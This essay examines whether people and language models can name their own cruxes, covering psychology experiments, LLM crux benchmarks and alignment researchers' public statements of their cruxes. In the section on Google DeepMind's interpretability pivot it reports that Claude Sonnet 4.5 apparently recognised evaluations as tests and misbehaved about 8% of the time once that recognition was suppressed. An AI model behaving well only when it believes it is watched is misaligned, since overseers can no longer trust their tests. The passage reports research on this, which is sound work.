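In experiments on "choice blindness", people explain a choice they didn't make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each. For three pairs, the experimenters used a card trick to hand back the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants caught 13% of the swaps at the time, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, which also describes replications with consumer products and moral decisions. A computerized version in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, had a similar detection rate of 16.9%. Participants there also came to prefer the faces they wrongly believed they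 had chosen, but the shift lasted for minutes but not for days.

*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes comparisons that found no significant difference in how certain, specific and emotional people's reasons were for real choices and swapped ones. If people can defend a choice they never made as fluently as a real one, a fluent account of a crux is poor evidence that changing their mind about it would change their conclusion.

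Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants notice the swap and keep quiet. Participants usually aren't invited to report mistakes, and accusing an experimenter of cheating is awkward. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a screen. In eight of 30 trials, they then saw the wrong photograph for five seconds before explaining their choice. Their pupils widened after the swaps, whether or not they said anything, and they often failed to report swaps they had noticed. A second experiment, with 23 people and pictures of faces, gave similar results.

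A wider pupil shows that the person registered something, but they may not have known that the picture was wrong. Only 11 people in the first experiment provided pupil data for the swaps that Grassi and colleagues classed as unreported. Still, someone who knows about the swap and politely invents a reason is not ignorant of their own mind, so the 13% overstates how blind people are.

Looking for reasons may also make a choice worse. In 1991 Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had a few dozen students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Students who only tasted and rated the jams gave ratings that correlated at 0.55 with the trained tasters' ranking. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was 0.11. An experiment on choosing university courses had a similar result. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people think of reasons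 that are easy to put into words, then adjust their preferences to fit them.

If that happens with cruxes, a researcher who has to name one may pick whatever is easiest to say and then let it guide their work. This would most harm people who have good research taste but can't explain it. But jam is a matter of taste, few students have practice judging it, and most people choose it without deliberating. Researchers already have to argue for their projects, so naming a crux may add little to the analysis they would do anyway.

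### A fairer test of self-knowledge

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier tests of whether people know how they weigh up options had mixed results, and that many of the methods were criticized. The researchers designed a more demanding test, in which each participant made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed on nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the actual choices.

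People's reported weights matched their actual weights well, with an average correlation of 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. The correlation was 0.57 in a study of films, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned money for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did, with correlations lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants therefore knew something about their reasons that they couldn't have worked out just by observing their own choices.

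About half the people in the home studies had used only one feature, which made it easy to report how they had chosen. When these people are excluded, the averages are still 0.75 and 0.82. Many people let one of nine features decide everything, which also bears on Lewis's claim that single cruxes are rare. The homes were imaginary, though, so people lost nothing by simplifying.

Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified the rule they had used, compared with 17% expected by chance. Accuracy varied widely between people, and none of the researchers' measures, including questionnaires about self-insight, reliably predicted it. So people who feel they know their own minds have little reason to trust their own stated cruxes more than other people's.

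These experiments address the complaint that the classic tasks were trivial, but their participants had an easier job than researchers do. The experimenters gave them a list of nine features and told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Researchers choose an agenda a few times in a career and have to work out the relevant features themselves. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, puts the typical correlation in earlier work at 0.40 to 0.70. At the lower end of that range, people listing their most important reasons would often put the wrong one first.

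### Predicting a change of mind

*Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) compared experts' predictions about changing their minds with what they later did. McDiarmid recruited psychologists, from graduate students up, and showed each one summaries of three published experiments that other laboratories were about to repeat on a large scale. The psychologists estimated how likely it was that each effect was real and not trivially small.

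Some of them, chosen at random, also read the plans for the new studies and said what they would believe after each of six possible results. A year to a year and a half later, everyone read the real results and gave a new credence, without a reminder of their earlier answers. The analysis covered 1,096 people. The table gives their average credences, split by whether the new evidence should have lowered or raised a person's confidence. The last row shows what Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, implies for someone who trusts the new result.

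| | Evidence should lower confidence | Evidence should raise confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new result | 63% | 68% |
| Predicted by those who made predictions | 31% | 70% |
| After the new result | 28% | 80% |
| Implied by Bayes's rule | 5% | 97% |

After bad news, the psychologists' confidence fell about as far as they had predicted, or slightly further. They had expected good news to make almost no difference, but it raised their confidence by 12 points. Contrary to McDiarmid's expectation, they did not change their minds less than they had predicted.

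They still updated much less than Bayes's rule required, but they had also predicted smaller updates than it required, so they seem to have known roughly how reluctant they would be. Personal investment made little difference. Among people who started with the same credence, final credence was only about two points higher for each step up a five-point scale of how much they cared about an effect.

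This is the most encouraging evidence that people can state their cruxes correctly, but it compares averages. If one person predicts a 50-point fall and shows a 20-point fall, while another predicts 20 and shows 50, the averages match although both people were wrong. The result of a repeat experiment is also direct evidence about the effect in question, whereas a research crux is usually at least one step removed from the decision, which leaves people more room to keep believing B after giving up the crux C.

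Political experts did worse by a stricter standard. Tetlock had asked them to give odds in advance, which determined how far they should shift their views once they knew the outcome. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book, that when a result surprised them, "foxes", who draw on many considerations, moved about 59% of the distance they should have. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, moved 19% of that distance and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Hedgehogs presumably find it easiest to name a crux, because so much of what they believe depends on one idea, but they were also the least likely to act on it.

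### Language models as a parallel case

Researchers can have a language model make the same decision nine times with no memory of its previous attempts, which is impossible with a person. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) compares the cruxes a model named in advance with those that emerged when it worked through the same question repeatedly. The paper defines a crux as a question on which separate runs take different sides and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

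Their main test used 59 games in an American college basketball tournament. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, forecast each game nine times from a fixed collection of scouting reports. The same model read all the reports and predicted which factual questions the forecasts would disagree about. It also compared every pair of finished forecasts and listed the questions they actually disagreed about. A second test covered 15 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, with about 30 runs each. Each run included its own web searches, and a different model predicted the cruxes from the question's wording alone.

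Reber and colleagues took up to 25 cruxes from each list and grouped those with effectively the same answer. In basketball, 13.4% of the groups had cruxes from both lists, compared with 39.2% when they shuffled the labels "predicted" and "discovered" at random. For the Metaculus events, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%.

The shuffle keeps the same 50 cruxes and randomly reassigns their labels, rather than generating random questions about basketball. A group of two therefore has a 51% chance of having one of each label, and the baseline is the score expected if the two lists were interchangeable. A model can score well below it and still name more relevant questions than blind guessing would.

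The predicted and discovered cruxes differed partly in how specific they were. For Iowa State's game against Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, while one discovered in the finished forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. In basketball, 91% of the discovered cruxes stated a figure, but only 32% of the predicted ones did. When Reber and colleagues asked the model for figures, 97% of the predictions included one. The overlap between the lists stayed at about 17%, and its gap below the baseline narrowed from 24.7 points to 16.4 only because the baseline fell. A gap also remained when they used stricter or looser definitions of a match, and when they used other models.

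Cruxes taken from a single finished forecast had a basketball gap of 6.4 points, against 26.8 for the advance predictions on the same comparison, and no gap on Metaculus. But the dozen or so cruxes from one forecast matched only 28.6% of the basketball cruxes found by comparing the other runs.

Reber and colleagues warn that because they count every crux equally, the model may have missed only questions that would hardly have moved the forecast. The size of the gap is also uncertain. It changed by about 11 points when a different model extracted the cruxes, and by about 10 points on Metaculus when they drew a second set of predictions. The program that decided whether two cruxes matched had been checked only against another language model's judgments. On Metaculus, the predicting model had to make its predictions without the web search results.

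A deeper problem is that the discovered cruxes are also stated reasons. They come from what the model wrote in each forecast, and nobody changed the facts it cited to see whether the forecast changed. Reber and colleagues' definition also excludes anything on which all the runs agree. If the model assumes in all nine forecasts that a star player is fit, his fitness isn't a crux under their definition, even though news of an injury might reverse every forecast. It would be a crux under CFAR's definition, and a model that named it in advance would have been right.

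### Cruxes that move a market

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tests a crux by how much a market price changes when the answer to the crux becomes known. The study took 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and gave eight models up to ten news articles about each. For each question, a model had to name one crux that would be settled within a window of about a month. A separate model then found out when the answer to the crux became known. The score measures how much the average market price changed between the 24 hours before that moment and the 24 hours after it, using the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as the 2023 study, but in bits (logarithms to base 2).

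The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits. Choosing a moment at random scored 0.007, and using hindsight to choose the moment of greatest movement scored 0.129. For a market that starts at 50%, these scores correspond to moves to about 57%, 55% and 71%. Only three of the eight models clearly beat random timing. Scores closely tracked general ability, so newer models may do better.

Small differences in wording greatly affected the scores. One question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of 2025. Five models generated cruxes about whether the police would arrest or charge a suspect, or something close to that, and these scored 0.135 when two arrests moved the market. Another model's crux was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The charges came four days after the arrests, when traders had already reacted to them, and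 that crux scored 0.002.

The method can give a vague crux a high score if its timing is good. For a market on whether the pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025, one model's crux was whether the group would hold formal talks about restarting its activities, and another's was whether its members would say anything publicly about their plans. A single announcement settled both, so both got the same high score. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure a crux caused a price change. But when they told three other models how the cruxes had turned out, the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes reduced those models' average squared error from 0.198 to 0.176.

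"Crux" therefore means something different in each case:

| | What makes C a crux | What has to be observed |
|---|---|---|
| CFAR | Giving up C would change a person's mind about B | That person's belief before and after losing C |
| Reber and colleagues | Runs of one model disagree about C, and the answer could have changed the conclusion | Differences between written forecasts |
| Dai and colleagues | Learning the answer to C changes beliefs about B | A market price before and after the answer |

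The models in CruxBench predicted what would move other people, so it doesn't test self-knowledge. Reber and colleagues' study is closer to the human question, but the comparison with people is loose. The model that named cruxes in advance had not yet formed a view, whereas Daniel has held his for years. He is more like a model that has finished one forecast, and the results were better in that condition. People in the rental study also knew their own reasons better than observers did, while the models predicted their own cruxes at most marginally better than they predicted another model's. The comparison is most useful as a warning about lists that people write before working through a decision. Such lists tend to contain sensible general factors, but the decision may depend on a particular fact that comes up later.

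### Checks a researcher can run

Hanna and Luis have already done the most important part by writing down their expected credences before the probe experiment. Hanna's credence in the interpretability hire was 72%, and she predicted that a failed probe would lower it to 30%. Suppose the probe fails and her credence drops only to 55%. If she accepts that the probe failed, she has some other reason to support the hire, and her next step is to identify it.

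A few precautions make the comparison more reliable. Hanna should give a fresh credence just before she sees the result, in case other news has moved her during the two weeks. She should give her credence after the result without looking at her old numbers, as McDiarmid's participants did. She could also predict her credence for several results, such as 5, 25, 35 and 70 sabotaged transcripts caught out of 100. If 25 and 35 would leave her with almost the same credence, her mind doesn't change at the pass mark of 30.

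Making a prediction may change what people do later, because they like to be consistent. McDiarmid therefore included a group that made no predictions. This effect is a nuisance for scientists studying self-knowledge, but Hanna may welcome it if it helps her follow the evidence.

She can also look for cruxes she has missed. The single-forecast results suggest writing out the whole case for the hire before picking out its cruxes. A month later, she could write the case again without consulting the first version. Any premise that appears in only one version, or that supports the hire in one and counts against it in the other, is worth checking. She could also look for premises she took for granted both times, since comparing the versions won't reveal them.

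As a further check, Luis can privately predict how far Hanna's view will move. If his guesses are regularly closer than hers, she should ask him what he thinks her cruxes are. One experiment is too few to judge by, but a research team gets small results every week, and each takes only a minute to predict. After 20 or so predictions, Hanna should average the size of her misses, ignoring their direction. Otherwise an overestimate of 25 points and an underestimate of 25 would cancel out, and her predictions would look perfect.

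## How alignment researchers state their cruxes in public

A public crux statement resembles the predictions Hanna and Luis wrote down for each other, but it is written for strangers. A complete statement has six parts: the research agenda, a belief the agenda depends on, the author's credence in that belief, an observation that would count against it, a date by which to expect the observation, and how the author would change course in response.

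Suppose Ruth publishes a statement about her work on training. A weak version might read:

> Our research assumes that good behavior carries over to new situations. If this turns out to be wrong, we will rethink our approach.

A complete version might read:

> We are developing better ways to train models after they have learned from text. This work depends on models that behave well on short tasks also behaving well on much longer ones, and we are 75% confident that they will. By December 2027 we will have trained three models on tasks of up to an hour and tested them on tasks that take a week. We think there is a 20% chance that at least two of them will misbehave more than five times as often per hour on the long tasks. If they do, our confidence will fall to 35%, and we will spend our 2028 budget on control. Otherwise it will rise to 85%, and we will continue this work.

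Nobody could hold Ruth to the weak version, because it doesn't specify what would show that the assumption was wrong. She could "rethink" her approach and carry on as before. A student reading the complete version knows which result to wait for, and a funder knows what to expect if that result is bad. The numbers in it also follow the averaging rule, since 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 85% = 75%. If Daniel accepted everything in it except the 20%, he and Ruth would know what they disagree about.

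Ruth could write a theory of impact without saying which step she doubts or what she would do if that step failed. She could also publish a forecast that gives the 20% without saying what depends on it. Scientists who preregister a study publish their hypotheses and methods before they collect data, so that they can't adjust them afterwards. If Ruth preregistered her experiment, readers would learn how she planned to analyze the results, but not whether a bad result would end the agenda.

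AI companies also publish conditional safety commitments, such as a promise to pause development if a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. The company is supposed to keep such a promise even if its leaders no longer see the point. Ruth's statement is mainly a prediction about her own judgment. If a bad result doesn't lower her confidence, she has misjudged herself or found a new reason, and she owes her readers an explanation. Promises are not necessarily firmer than predictions. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics were still citing the decision in November, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026).

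### Shlegeris's five cruxes

One of the fullest statements of cruxes by an alignment researcher is *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a talk that Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, gave to students at Stanford in January 2020. He set out to describe the argument that had persuaded him, whether or not it should persuade anyone else. He also encouraged the students to write out every step of such arguments, even if they could only put a question mark beside some steps.

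His argument had five steps. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant an AI that can do all the kinds of thinking that humans do.

| Belief | Credence, if the beliefs above it are true |
|---|---|
| AGI would transform a world like the present one | 95% |
| AGI may well arrive within 50 years, before anything else as disruptive | 60% |
| Researchers can do good by thinking ahead about it | 70% |
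| Developers will use good solutions to alignment | 70% |
| His own research is the useful kind | 50% |

Multiplying these gives about 14%, his credence that all five are true. That could still be enough to justify the work, given the stakes. But he noted afterwards that 14% was somewhat lower than his real enthusiasm. By the logic of Lewis's crux rule, if his research could help only when all five beliefs were true, he could be at most 14% confident that it would help. So either he was too enthusiastic, or the research could also help in ways the chain left out.

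Shlegeris gave conditions for changing course mainly under the second belief. He thought AGI was about 70% likely within 50 years, and said that if he learned there was no way it would happen by then, he should "probably really rethink" his life plans. He would also give AI safety lower priority if he expected scientists to scan a human brain and run it on a computer before anyone built AGI. These are real cruxes, but he didn't say what evidence would settle them or when. One commenter suggested that, to justify changing course, an argument about timing alone would have to bring the chance of transformative AI within 50 years below about 10%. According to another comment, the right threshold depends on who is deciding. Even at 2%, someone in charge of the effective altruism movement's resources might want 20 or 30 people to work on the problem.

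He said least about the fifth belief, because MIRI did not disclose all its research. When a student asked whether MIRI chose its work by this kind of reasoning, he answered "No" and said he used the five steps to decide whether to do a different job altogether. On technical questions he mostly deferred to Nate Soares, who ran MIRI. He once had to choose between MIRI and working for Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher. MIRI had more use for his programming skills, and he considered Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano all much smarter than himself, which made it two to one for MIRI. His choice of research therefore depended on a belief outside the five, about whose judgment to trust.

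Rohin Shah, who now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that only the first two beliefs were cruxes for him. He thought that even if research done now didn't solve alignment, it could train people to solve later problems, earn the field credibility with AI developers, and show which systems were too risky to deploy. These other benefits may explain why 14% felt too low to Shlegeris. But nearly any competent safety research trains people and builds credibility, so cruxes based on these benefits support working on safety in general and give little guidance on which agenda to choose.

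Shah also read more into one belief than Shlegeris had intended. In a draft summary for his newsletter, Shah wrote that researchers both can and need to think ahead about alignment. Shlegeris replied that he had said only that they can. If later researchers would solve the same problems in time without early work, "need to" would be false, but early work might still be worth something. Shah is an expert who had read the talk closely, so less careful readers probably misunderstand such statements more often.

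### How the five beliefs have fared

The belief about timing looks much stronger in late 2026. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe preparing for the possibility that Google's next Gemini models will drive AI research.

Shlegeris has become more pessimistic about the fourth belief, that developers will use good solutions. In 2020 he thought they probably would if an aligned AI cost only 10% more to build and anyone could understand the explanation within a day. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, he said the technical problem now looked easier. He thought developers could deal with much of it by taking about 40 known measures, none of which seemed very hard, but he was far less hopeful than before about how many they would take. If this cut his fourth credence from 70% to 35%, the product of the five would fall to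 7%. It would also make easy measures that a busy company might adopt more attractive than demanding ones, but the chain can't show this effect.

His job changes mostly concerned the fifth belief. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the main research program it had started in 2017, much of it undisclosed, had largely failed. Shlegeris moved to Redwood Research, a nonprofit, and was leading its interpretability work when he appeared on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

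That agenda didn't last either. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt recall what changed their minds in late 2022. Redwood had developed a way to score how well an explanation accounts for what a model does. When the team applied it to explanations that researchers had given over the years, the scores were unimpressive. Greenblatt had also been studying how very small language models predict whether the next word is "is" or "was". He found a mass of overlapping rules of thumb, and the only obvious way to reproduce their effect was to train another model. Redwood later turned to control, the kind of work Daniel does.

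These were good reasons to leave, but nobody could have predicted the move from the 2020 talk, which included no test of whether research was "the good kind". Shlegeris's explanations in hindsight are also inconsistent about whether the agenda was sound but badly pursued or was itself the mistake. On the podcast, he first says that the main error was tying projects too closely to an end goal, when the team should have looked around with curiosity, like biologists with the first microscope. Shortly afterwards he agrees with Greenblatt that they shouldn't have done interpretability at all.

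The evidence for the third belief, in the value of thinking ahead, is mixed. Shlegeris and Greenblatt had hoped that colleagues at another organization would make quick progress in alignment theory, but they didn't. On the other hand, Shlegeris thinks that if he and Greenblatt had thought harder at the time about how AI would develop, they would have chosen better research.

Shah's routes to impact are visible in his team's record. The team advised on more than 70 pieces of outside research in two years. Shah and Farquhar also think it helped persuade the field that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is worth preserving and monitoring. The team used to avoid work on aligning current Gemini models, partly because they seemed poor analogies for future risks. It now believes that progress on them has a good chance of carrying over to the systems that matter.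 Ruth's agenda depends on whether such progress carries over, but Shah and Farquhar don't give a probability or name a result that would reverse the decision to work on current models.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team left a more detailed record of changing direction. For much of 2024 it worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of them active at a time. Researchers hoped each component would match a concept a person could recognize. In an April 2024 update, Google DeepMind said the team's two main goals were to do more basic science on SAEs and to apply them to larger models. Later that year, in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) called interpretability one of three "big bets". They reported new SAE designs that reproduced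 a model's activity more accurately for a given number of active components. Neither update named a result that would lead the team to stop this work.

Before Anthropic's May 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Stephen Casper, a researcher outside the company, published probabilities for ten things it might achieve. The paper's score in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) equals the number of things it achieved minus the number he expected, which is the sum of his probabilities. It achieved three and he had expected 3.74, so it scored −0.74. He was most concerned that it didn't show SAEs beating simpler methods at a practical task.

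Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had also named this test in public by opening a forecasting question on whether SAEs would beat other methods at a practical task within the next year. In October 2024 the forecast stood at 63%. This supplied an observation, a date and a credence, but not what anyone would do if the answer was no. Casper published another list of predictions that month, about the next SAE paper from any of three companies. Shah objected to using the paper as the deadline, because its date depends on what its authors consider enough to publish, and advised Casper to use a calendar date.

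In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the team's own test of SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. They built detectors for harmful requests and tried them on requests disguised in unfamiliar ways. A linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of detector, was nearly perfect. Detectors using about 20 SAE components did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

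The team then gave SAE research lower priority, but Smith and colleagues write that this result alone would not have been enough to justify this. Other groups had found negative results on other tasks, and convincing successes were scarce. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, found that simple methods did about as well even in uses where SAEs had seemed promising. In a post about the paper, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months before. So several considerations led to the decision, which makes it closer to Karnofsky's cluster thinking than to the failure of one crux.

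A reader questioned whether detecting harmful requests was a good test of SAEs. Smith and colleagues had expected a detector made of understandable parts to cope better with unfamiliar cases. The reader found the argument for this rather weak, and thought its failure was as much evidence about interpretability in general as about SAEs. Smith and colleagues had also become less confident in the argument. They said they might return to SAEs if there were a particularly important and tractable line of research or significant progress on the method's main flaws. They set no threshold for either, but these conditions still give another team a place to start.

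In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the complete reverse-engineering of models as its goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* has a section on which of the team's beliefs are "load-bearing", which means nearly the same as being cruxes. The section is candid but includes few true cruxes. The team's priority is for AGI to go well, but it would take roughly the same approach if it had other goals. It also wants results within about ten years, both because AGI may come soon and because research with frequent feedback makes faster progress. The team writes that either reason is enough to support some of its approach, so neither is a crux for that part, though the two may form a conjunctive crux.

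Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used an example from Anthropic to explain the new approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared never to misbehave on Anthropic's tests, but researchers suspected that it was recognizing them as tests. When they adjusted the model's internal activity to suppress this recognition, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than a much simpler technique.

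A Google DeepMind team says it learned little in its first six months working on SAEs about whether they could deliver what it had hoped for. It had measured how closely SAEs reproduced a model's activity without knowing how close was close enough. For every test, it now asks whether success would change anyone's mind about progress toward the goal. It aims to limit exploratory projects to two weeks, after which the researchers look for an objective test of their findings and move on if there isn't one. Unlike most statements about whole agendas, this rule includes a deadline and a change of course.

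By the end of 2024, Casper and Nanda had publicly named beating simpler methods as a test for SAEs, and SAEs failed that test in 2025. The team's two updates from 2024 did not mention it.

### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI (2024) explained a larger change in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. It considered alignment research very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and thought that ChatGPT's release and similar developments had made many groups more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) listed public communication and policy as the new top priority, ahead of technical research, and described MIRI as relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. By December, MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely without such an effort, though it still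 supported some technical work.

MIRI was publicly pessimistic about research well before 2024. It declared its main research program a failure in 2020, and in 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. Its hope for policy came later, after the public reaction to ChatGPT, which was released in late 2022. Pessimism about research alone had not been enough to make MIRI put policy first. The decision seems to have depended on how research compared with the best alternative, which changed when policy began to look more promising.

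Most public statements leave out this comparison. They list what has to be true for an agenda to work, but not how good another option would have to become before the author switched. Even Ruth's complete version has this gap, because a breakthrough in control might be a reason to change course no matter how well her three models behaved. MIRI also gave no probabilities in these announcements and did not say what would lead it back to technical research, so readers have to guess how it would respond to an unexpected success in alignment.

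### Conversations in search of cruxes

In late 2021 MIRI held and later published a series of long written discussions between Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano and other researchers. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether AI would transform the world suddenly or through a few years of visibly accelerating change. They found it hard to name events in the next few years that they would predict differently. One they found was whether AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

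AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Yudkowsky had given the event at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now favor Yudkowsky by at least two to one. If AI had failed, forecasts of 16% and 8% would have favored Christiano by only about 1.1 to one (92 to 84). The result is modest evidence about whose picture of AI progress is better. It has little bearing on which alignment research to fund, and neither forecaster had said it would change his research agenda.

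Karnofsky and Soares came closer to a shared crux. In March 2023 Karnofsky published a summary of a long exchange between them, after they had revised the summary until both were reasonably happy with it. They discussed AI trained to do research good enough to advance alignment. Soares was about 85% confident that, without special precautions, such training would also give the AI dangerous tendencies, such as seeking power because it is useful for almost any goal. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely. The summary lists possible cruxes and future observations that might move one of them toward the other's view. Karnofsky moved somewhat toward Soares's view but still disagreed.

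The exchange had an advantage over a statement written by one person, because each man could correct the other's account before anyone else read it. Its subject also affects the choice of research. If Soares is right, a plan to have AI do most of the work on alignment is likely to go wrong at the first step.

### Cruxes that other people identify

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Shah also tried to map the field's disagreements, publishing a diagram with arrows from contested hypotheses about AI to the scenarios and research agendas that each one supports. The diagram helps two people find where they disagree. But the arrows show what Cottier and Shah thought each hypothesis supported, and a particular researcher's agenda may depend on something else. Shah's reply to Shlegeris a few months later shows how much cruxes can vary, since three of Shlegeris's five were not cruxes for Shah.

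*Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organization FAR AI published in 2024, reports interviews with 17 experts about the future of AI and the best ways to make it safe. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be much like the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. For two of the seven, this forecast was not a crux for their choice of research, though it may seem to be one for anyone who studies present models. They thought researchers should concentrate on language models however likely human-level AI was to resemble them, because nobody can study a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

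The interviewer asked each expert which research direction was most promising, what its theory of change was, and whether it could backfire. The standard questions didn't include what would make the expert give up on that direction. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. The answers show more division than an outsider might expect. Seven people accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. These counts are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview.

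In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast and sort the premises into types, such as facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. They then compared optimists with pessimists to find "root" disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the two sides settled something else. On existential risk, causal claims made up 40% of the roots and forecasts 26%, both well above their shares of all premises. Facts about the present made up 19%, about half their share of all premises.

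One comparison was between Yann LeCun, who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. In the models' analysis, four of the men's disagreements depended on whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. This question should not be called their double crux, because nobody asked either man whether an answer would change his mind. An answer would also leave two other root disagreements, including whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from a catastrophic failure.

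Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that what people say on a podcast may not match their private reasoning. For 76% of the conclusions, the models also had to supply at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which is good evidence that the models represented the speakers fairly. But a transcript can't show whether a speaker would drop a conclusion if they gave up one of its premises.

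### Who asks for cruxes

Field reviews and training programs usually ask for a theory of impact rather than a crux statement. In Arb Research's 2025 survey, *Shallow Review*, the entry on pragmatic interpretability gives a theory of change, the general approach, some researchers' names, a staffing estimate and a list of publications. Its page on Google DeepMind lists the company's public alignment agenda, its safety framework and published critiques. The survey's list of assumptions behind iterative alignment comes closer to stating cruxes, but readers still have to work out which assumptions would end the agenda if they failed. MATS, a large program that trains new alignment researchers, has asked participants for research plans that include a threat model and a theory of change.

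The expectation that researchers will state their cruxes is strongest in online discussion, but The Unjournal's table suggests that few do so even there, although the table may well be missing some examples. A handful of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* objected to the project itself because they thought people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories of impact. For now, some researchers admire the habit of stating cruxes in public and a few practice it, but the usual formats for describing research do not require it.

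Funders have occasionally published their own cruxes. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced a prize for arguments that would change its views on AI. It put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 15%, assuming AGI arrived by 2070. An argument that moved this estimate below 7% or above 35% could win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% could win $1.5 million. Few public statements have been so exact about how large a change of mind would count. FTX collapsed that November, before the Fund had judged the entries, and the Fund closed.

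Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes for essays on when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It received 135 entries and chose six winners. The judges said they did not endorse every argument in the winning essays and had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. Open Philanthropy also gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters had rated the risk from AI very low. It called those results the best recent challenge to its views on AI, but announced no change to its probabilities or its grants.

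## When naming a crux improves the choice of research

Researchers do change agendas without announcing their cruxes in advance, as Redwood and MIRI did. Publishing a crux is worth the trouble only if it leads to a better choice, or to the same choice sooner. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. The choice of agenda depends on a belief that the researcher can name.
2. Someone can test that belief before the researcher has to choose, at a cost worth paying.
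3. At least one possible result would change the choice.
4. The researcher would act on that result, or a reader who controls money or staff would.

Ruth's complete statement about her work on training meets all four conditions on paper. If a bad result came and she didn't move her 2028 budget to control research, her funder could move it.

If Ruth can't identify the belief her choice depends on, she will probably publish a different belief as her crux, and readers will wait for a result that won't affect what she does.

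A belief that nobody can test in time may be worth knowing about, but it can't help decide which research to fund this year. For example, future models may reason in vectors instead of words, and Google DeepMind considers it extremely important to be able to detect deception in such reasoning. But its researchers are so unsure what these models will look like that they find the problem hard to study productively now, and in such cases they usually prefer to wait.

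Other results can change Ruth's forecast without changing how she would spend the money.

Finally, people may see the result and do nothing. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah (2021) observes that many researchers start on a problem by circumstance and then find it hard to leave. He suggests that they take a week or two every year or two to list the most promising alternatives and ask which they would choose if starting from scratch. If the crux was stated publicly, a funder who hasn't already committed the money can act when the researcher won't.

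### What a test is worth

A small example shows how much a test can improve a decision. A funder has to choose between two agendas. Agenda A is worth 10 if a claim C is true and nothing if C is false, while agenda B is worth 5 either way. The funder thinks there is a 70% chance that C is true.

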